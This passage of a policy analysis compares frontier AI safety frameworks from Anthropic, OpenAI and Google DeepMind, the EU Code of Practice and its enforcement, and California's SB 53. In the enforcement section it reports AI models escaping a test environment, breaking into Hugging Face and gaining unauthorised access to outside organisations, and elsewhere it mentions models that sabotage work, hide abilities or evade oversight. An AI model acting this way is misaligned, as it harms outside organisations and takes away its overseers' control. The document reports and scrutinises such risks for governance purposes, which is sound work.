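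The rewrite also requires Anthropic to assess the overall risk of its models every few months and explain in a report whether the benefits justify it. If an important part of the case for going ahead is that competitors are just as dangerous, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. Version 3.2 later let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a published risk report. It also lets the company show fully unredacted reports to as few as 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see them. Anthropic says it restricted access because the company has grown and some of the information is very sensitive.

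Changes to definitions can matter as much as changes to commitments. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, one threshold for automated AI research was a doubling in the speed of progress, measured in effective compute. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, and Anthropic estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth in one year would be a factor of 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Version 3.4 still requires a doubling but adds conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

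In July 2026, Anthropic also settled a difficult case, in which AI does much of the research and makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress run out and the overall pace stays level. This does not cross the threshold, because Anthropic wants it to mark the start of runaway acceleration, and a level pace gives no sign of that. The definition is reasonable, but the same threshold also determines when a model counts as "highly capable". A technical correction to the definition therefore also changes when Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply, and when the company must have a heavily redacted risk report reviewed by outsiders.

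Version 2.2 set its lower threshold at a model that could do an entry-level researcher's work. A model that reached it required the ASL-3 security standard and a written case that the model's own goals posed no unacceptable risk. A new threshold partly covers the same concern about a model's goals. It applies to AI systems that could plausibly sabotage important work, and Anthropic promises to describe these models' behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk in its risk reports.

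### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk, but it would now release a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

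OpenAI also stopped evaluating how well its models persuade people, an area in which its recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The old rule would have blocked the release of a model one level higher. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring how people use its models. It also added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the result as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

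The new framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had made some of its safeguards depend on whether other developers adopted them, and Anthropic's footnote was in force by May. So by the middle of 2025, all three leading companies had said publicly that their safeguards might depend on what their competitors did.

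*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave during internal use. But the article said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not said how certain it must be that its safeguards work. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was relying on ordinary layers of defence against dangers that might overwhelm them.

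The framework has since had one serious test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models, and said its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and said the company had delayed parts of the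 model's development and release.

This is the best evidence so far that a published threshold can slow a company down. OpenAI had written the threshold in advance, told the public when a model seemed to reach it, and accepted delays. But it might have paused without any framework, because it also gave another reason for slowing down. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

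OpenAI then began rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company described an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. It has described stricter measures than the old ones, including monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this.

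Google DeepMind's latest revision also tightened its commitments. In April 2026, the company added "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches one of the main thresholds. It described the change in an addition to its announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. Anthropic, under the same competitive pressure, had loosened its own standard for sophisticated insiders a year earlier, although the two standards have different starting points.

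Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to separate their voluntary frameworks from their legal ones. Anthropic writes that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and that it deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. If a law makes only the compliance document binding, a company can keep its most ambitious promises in its voluntary framework and change them whenever it likes.

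### Whether publication made weakening visible

Publication made the largest changes visible. Journalists reported OpenAI's 2025 revision within about a day. Anthropic says in its new policy that it has abandoned its earlier approach, and METR keeps an index of all nine versions, so anyone can compare the old promise with its replacement.

Smaller changes are harder to find. Anthropic's changelog entry for July 2026 lists five changes, down to how outside reviewers may divide a report between them. The entry for February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its central promise, consists of two sentences and a link to a separate explanation. The changelog does not mention that the threshold for an entry-level researcher disappeared, or that a threshold once covering radiological and nuclear weapons now covers only chemical and biological ones. Zhu also finds that companies' own accounts reveal little.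 Stelling and colleagues ask companies to log and justify every change, because outsiders otherwise cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

Publishing the frameworks did not prevent companies from weakening them. Anthropic's footnote about lowering its safeguards was public for at least nine months before the company made that reasoning the basis of its policy. Critics attacked OpenAI's clause about competitors as soon as it appeared, and the framework containing it was still in force when Astra reached the "Critical" level. Publicity may have had smaller effects. In April 2026, five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic added that it might pause even where its conditional promises do not apply. This looks like a response to criticism, though the company called it a clarification. No one can know what the companies would have done if their frameworks had been secret.

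Publication also matters for Anthropic's conditional promises. The company will hold back to match its competitors' safeguards only if it has strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model, so a single competitor that publishes nothing can release it from that promise. Voluntary publication has not removed this excuse, but requiring every developer to publish would. Frameworks alone would not meet Anthropic's condition, because they describe only what a company intends to do, and Anthropic asks for evidence that competitors can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Competitors would also have to publish test results and give outsiders some way to check them.

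## The European Union's framework, filed with the regulator

The European Union leaves most of that checking to a regulator. A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice sends its full framework to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, along with a detailed report on each of its most advanced models. The public gets only a summary, and only under certain conditions. The Code requires much more of the framework than the Seoul commitments did, though it guarantees the public less access to it.

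### A binding law and a voluntary code

The binding requirements are in Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the law firm Steptoe, a model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can also designate a model. *Article 55*, a copy of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk broadly. It includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale.

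Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four duties for developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Developers of open-source models with systemic risk have these duties too, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

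Article 55 does not require a company to write a framework, set a threshold or publish its safety policy. The framework comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission released on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. However, according to the Code's statement of objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

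### What the framework must contain

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security, the first of which is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. It defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a signatory that took the term literally would have to use better methods than its industry already accepts.

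The work starts with identifying risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

This list overrides some choices that companies made in their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion under its own framework in April 2025, and Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from one of its thresholds. Both companies signed the Code, so they must now give the AI Office an assessment of the risks they dropped. Signatories must also search for risks that are not on the list, using a structured process and open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. Most companies scored near zero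 on searching for unlisted risks in the SaferAI study.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be in words rather than numbers, and "moderate" is one of the Code's examples.

The company then sets risk tiers, the Code's version of thresholds. For the four listed risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier must define another. The framework must describe the mitigations that each tier requires and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier that any of the company's models has reached. For other risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

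The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies that method. It must add a safety margin, since its tests may have missed an ability or someone may get around its safeguards. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or withdraw it as necessary, add mitigations and repeat the assessment.

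On paper, this is firmer than anything the leading companies now promise voluntarily. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model, and Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors do. The Code has no such exception. But it sets a minimum standard only for how a company reasons about its thresholds. Each company still writes its own criteria and chooses the level of its thresholds, so one could try to define a risk as acceptable whenever a rival's model is equally dangerous. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the justification was good enough.

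Safety mitigations must hold up against people who try to defeat them. The company must also name the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include an outside group equivalent to about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also include insiders, a term that Samwald and colleagues extend to senior managers and to the model itself. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that one of its security standards need not stop sophisticated insiders, which seems to conflict with this requirement. A model is exempt from the security rules if a more capable one is already free to download.

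The framework must also state what triggers a new round of lighter tests, such as an amount of training compute, a stage of development or wider access. The company carries out a full assessment before release. It repeats the assessment when something undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models.

The company has to divide responsibility for all this clearly. Under the Code, one arrangement is presumed sufficient. A board committee oversees the risks, and the executives who run research and products manage them. A different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors the work, and an internal audit function reports to the board. This arrangement would be new for many of the companies in the SaferAI study.

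The company must review the framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that it isn't following the framework. A serious incident can be such a reason. The review must list every time the company departed from the framework and explain why. Each update needs a changelog that describes what changed and why.

Most of these steps have deadlines:

| Event | What the company must do |
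|---|---|
| It notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Approve its framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release |
| It approves the framework or an update | Give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days |
| It releases a model | Give the AI Office a model report by then, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith |
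| Six months pass | Update the report on its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| A serious incident occurs | Report within two days of learning of the model's role if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Publication has no deadline. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version of their framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material if publishing it would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company doesn't have to publish even a summary of its framework if all its models are at least about as safe as models that have already been through the process or were on the market before the Code. The company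 makes the first judgement about when publication is necessary, because the chapter doesn't assign that decision to anyone.

A company could file in full the invented hacking entry given at the start, with its ten replica networks and 200 hours of outside testing. It could then publish a summary stating only that it tests its models for cyber offence and restricts access to the dangerous ones, and argue that it left out the figures because they would help attackers. The AI Office could hold the company to the 200 hours, but nobody else would know about the figure. The changelog goes to the AI Office as part of the full framework, and the public summary need not reproduce it. Even the AI Office may have to ask for the yearly list of departures from the framework, because the duty to file covers only the framework and its updates.

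The case for confidential filing is easiest to make for model reports, which contain samples of what the model wrote during tests, the known limits of its safeguards and an outline of how the company plans to develop it over the next six months. Attackers would want the samples and the safeguards' limits, and competitors would want the plans. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. The Act protects what they send, including trade secrets, under the rules cited in *Article 55*, and a company might admit to a regulator, but never on its website, that it broke its own framework. Publication could also encourage companies to lower their safety standards to match their competitors'.

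These arguments are weaker for the framework itself. It mostly consists of thresholds, planned mitigations and decision rules, which the leading companies already publish. Forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier are more sensitive, but a company could remove them and publish the rest.

Publishing the frameworks also lets people outside the AI Office read them, and the Office has few staff to do so itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain study that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. METR, SaferAI and Zhu all based their comparisons on public documents, and could not have made them if only the Office had the texts.

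The Code does provide one check that does not rely on the company's own judgement. Signatories must normally give some independent evaluators free access to their released models, and they may not usually delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. The public can learn something about the model from these findings, but little about what the company promised to do.

Confidentiality also makes the framework less useful as an international minimum. A regulator in Seoul or Delhi learns nothing from a confidential file in Brussels, and neither does a competitor. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on evidence about its rivals, which such a file can't provide. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested soon after the Code appeared that the chapter might shape global expectations as a minimum standard. The chapter's list of contents is well suited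 to that role, but its publication rule is not, because it gives the framework, which other countries could use, almost the same protection as test data that should stay secret.

### Who signed and what they have published

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European developers to which the safety chapter may never apply, because it covers only the few companies with the most advanced models. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

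Meta refused to sign the Code. Euronews (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Nine of the twenty companies that made the Seoul promise, including xAI, have signed at least the safety chapter. The other eleven include Meta and the three Chinese developers (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu).

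A company that doesn't sign the Code is still bound by the Act. It must either satisfy the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance" or follow European harmonised standards where these cover the duties. The first option could involve a document much like a framework, but the company would have to persuade the Commission without the Code's template, and it would not have promised to publish a summary. Signing should be easier. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

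OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which covers both the EU and California, is the clearest example of a public document written for these rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and xAI also have public frameworks, but they began as voluntary policies. Anthropic keeps legal definitions in separate compliance documents, so its best-known framework may not be the one it files. Mistral and IBM signed the Code although neither had published the kind of framework it promised in Seoul. Mistral has now accepted a duty to give a regulator a framework if it offers a model with systemic risk.

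The chapter creates no public register that outsiders could use to check which companies have filed, or to compare a company's public policy with the version the AI Office holds. Cost is a weak excuse for having no document at all, because METR (2025) has released a free template based mainly on the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies had a year to prepare before the Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), obtain access to a model and evaluate it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall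 a model. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel matters when a framework is confidential, because employees may be the only people who know whether the company follows it.

The EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus shortly before these powers took effect. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and introduced a ban from December 2026 on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material. High-risk systems are a separate category covering particular uses of AI, and Lawfare noted during the negotiations that the delay did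 not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93. The Commission has shown little interest in adding more safeguards. When journalists asked in September about a proposal to slow AI development, a spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place".

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies, and those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that the requests concerned security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, believes the Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way. If so, the Code is becoming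 the standard by which the Office judges Meta as well.

By then, the Office already faced harder cases. In May, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report the Act required. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to another Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act, so Benifei's complaint is fair only if the notice came after the post.

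In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU AI Office had asked them for information after finding the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is good evidence for giving a regulator the power to demand documents, since the two companies already publish more than most of their competitors.

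Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that the company is still testing. The Commission says that the duties apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply before then. Under the Code, which is clearer on this point, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to manage risks throughout a model's life and to continue development only if they found the risks acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested examining whether companies are keeping their commitments under the Code. But the Code is only a means of complying with the Act, so a company might argue that its promises don't give the Office powers beyond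 those in the Act.

Pandit also doubted that a recall would achieve much, since a company can say that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. For models still in testing, he thought it would be more useful to order the company to change how it tests them, and he mentioned restricting their internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problems.

The first formal cases may settle some of this. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) that the AI Office could open proceedings against the two companies that month or in January. If the Office relies on the frameworks the companies filed, the public may learn from the cases what those frameworks required.

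## California's SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to post their frameworks on their websites and lets the state sue those that don't follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as the first state bill aimed at potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law closely matches the minimum requirement that Anthropic proposed, so its gaps are likely to reappear wherever governments copy it.

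### Which developers the law covers

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), gives different duties to two groups of developers. Summaries of the law contradict one another about whom it covers, and the two cited here are each half right. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that "frontier AI developers" must publish a framework. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, described the Act as applying to large developers with revenue above $500 million.

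A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The law can therefore apply to a company before its first large training run ends. It doesn't seem to apply to a company that downloads someone else's frontier model and makes small adjustments, because that company hasn't used enough computing power itself.

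A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so a large technology company qualifies with its first frontier model, while a start-up could train several before qualifying.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
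| Framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No extra duty |
| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state a confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
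| False statements | None about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | None about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who work on these risks | Provide an anonymous reporting channel |
| Civil penalty in the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row is surprising because a start-up that trained a frontier model and hid a serious incident would break the law, but the Act's penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers.

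The Act doesn't require the state to publish a list of covered companies, and outsiders often can't see a company's training compute or, if it is privately held, its revenue. Legislators were aware of this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, taking into account whether anyone other than the developer can verify that it meets them.

The first of those recommendations is due by 1 January 2027, which may explain why accounts also differ on when the law starts. The companies' duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The 2027 date applies to reports that state bodies must write, including summaries of incidents and of whistleblower complaints. The National Law Review distinguishes obligations already in effect from deadlines in 2027.

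### Ten subjects and no required answers

The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly by scale. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
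- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes falls in share prices, lawful activity by the federal government, and information that is already public in a similar form. It also excludes damage that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total.

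The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
2. defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
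5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. securing the weights of unreleased models
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself so that it actually carries out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

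The tenth item fills a gap that critics had noticed in the Seoul commitments, but it is hard to write about well. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on the specific information companies should give. They propose that companies disclose what an internal model can do, how staff use it, which safeguards apply and who oversees it.

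SB 53 requires each developer to describe how it "approaches" risk, which lets companies set their own thresholds. California could have set one threshold itself, for example by banning the release of any model that breaks into five of ten test networks until an outside team has failed to get past its safeguards. Every company would then have had to run the same test and stop at the same result. Under SB 53, one company can set its threshold at five networks, another can set it at ten, and a third can describe its threshold without numbers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks.

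SB 53 defines a catastrophe but does not limit how likely one may be. A company must describe how it identifies models that could contribute to 50 deaths, but it can decide for itself whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is acceptable, and it does not have to state a probability.

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. This makes the framework legally binding, unlike the Seoul promises, but it also gives companies a reason to write commitments too vague to breach, because the state can more easily prove a violation when the wording is exact.

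### Redactions, revisions and penalties

A company may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The public can read everything else in the framework, but no official routinely sees the redacted material, because the company doesn't have to send it to anyone. In the EU, the regulator holds the whole framework and the public may get a summary.

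The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't define "material", set a standard for the justification, or forbid changes that weaken the framework. It also doesn't specify which version the company must follow during the 30 days. A company might relax a threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish its reasons four weeks later, though it's unclear whether a court would accept this.

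The rule would still apply to some changes that companies have made silently. In early 2025, Meta replaced the file containing its framework without changing the version number. Zhu found that the new file no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones. Under SB 53, a company that did this would have to publish a reason if the change counted as material.

Zhu also compared revisions from before and after the law took effect. Readers of the companies' own accounts could not clearly identify 60% of the material changes in three earlier revisions, and 67% in five later ones. This is a weak test of the law, because one of the five is Anthropic's voluntary policy, which Anthropic does not use to comply with SB 53, and another is from Naver, in South Korea. Without those two, the later figure is 66% (85 of 129 changes), based on Zhu's counts. There is no sign yet that the 30-day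 rule has made changes easier to see, though three revisions are too few for a firm conclusion.

One of the three raises a different worry, because the legal minimum gave a company that was already doing more a respectable reason to do less. Microsoft had promised to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026, it changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum in both SB 53 and the EU's Code. According to its changelog, Microsoft was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but neither set of rules required it to review the framework less often.

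The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements. For a large developer, this covers statements about whether it is following its framework, whether in model reports, interviews or anywhere else. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, so a competitor or research group that discovers a breach has to persuade that office to act. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, far below the EU's maximum fine. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a company that skips a required test and then offers the model to customers for 100 days may have committed one violation or many. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a company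 violating its own framework.

### How outside audits entered and left the bill

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was much stricter. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee safety rules and set auditing standards. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of academics and other experts, who published recommendations in June 2025.

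Wiener wrote SB 53 as well, and used it to put those recommendations into law. In July 2025, the bill gained a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The Assembly committee approved the bill by ten votes to none, but by 5 September legislators had removed the audits. The committee's later analysis explains that they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and lists these changes among others:

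| | Earlier version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue line for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change the law's coverage | The Attorney General, by regulation | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
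| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Employees only |

The United States Studies Centre says SB 53 sets fines of up to $10 million and lets the Attorney General adjust the definition of a large developer. Both provisions were in the earlier version of the bill, so the Centre probably used an outdated text.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September but maintained that a federal law would be better. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

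The audits removed from the bill were its main way of checking whether a company had followed its framework, though they would not have begun until the law's fifth year. The leading companies already voluntarily published most of what the bill still required them to publish. This probably helped the bill pass and has made it easy to copy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks, and cites bills in five states, including Michigan and Massachusetts. New York later passed its own version, and Illinois restored a duty to commission audits.

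### "Trust but verify"

The argument for the law comes from the experts Newsom convened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning in more detail in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing such laws. Like Anthropic, they worry about writing detailed rules too early, but they also warn that waiting may leave people unprotected. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. Legislators can use the evidence to write better rules later.

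On this view, even an unimpressive framework is useful. If every company describes its biological thresholds vaguely, legislators learn where a future minimum standard is most needed. The argument is weaker if legislators can't tell whether a company does what it describes, because a false description is worse than no evidence.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that nothing in the law systematically checks whether companies comply. The text of SB 53 supports this. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and it receives the summaries on internal use, but the law doesn't assign any official to read the frameworks or compare them with what companies do. The EU's AI Office can demand test logs or examine a model, but SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services those powers. The framework must describe the company's approach to using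 third parties, but that approach can be minimal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which it could satisfy without consulting anyone.

Supporters can point to checks that don't depend on inspectors. Employees who work on catastrophic risk are well placed to notice a skipped test, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report violations to the Attorney General. The ban on false statements discourages companies from covering up a breach, and outsiders can compare the model reports with the framework.

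These checks work only if someone notices a problem and speaks up. The incident reports also cover a narrow range of events, since most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a model broke into another company's servers and caused modest damage, its developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

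Singer and colleagues concede part of the objection. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI companies and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also say California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. Since the guide was written, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, both companies the law regulates, while another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which helps administer it. Anthropic, which had supported the bill, had already reached a similar view of transparency laws in June.

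### What companies published to comply

The law has probably led developers to publish longer frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The Institute judged that these frameworks still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions.

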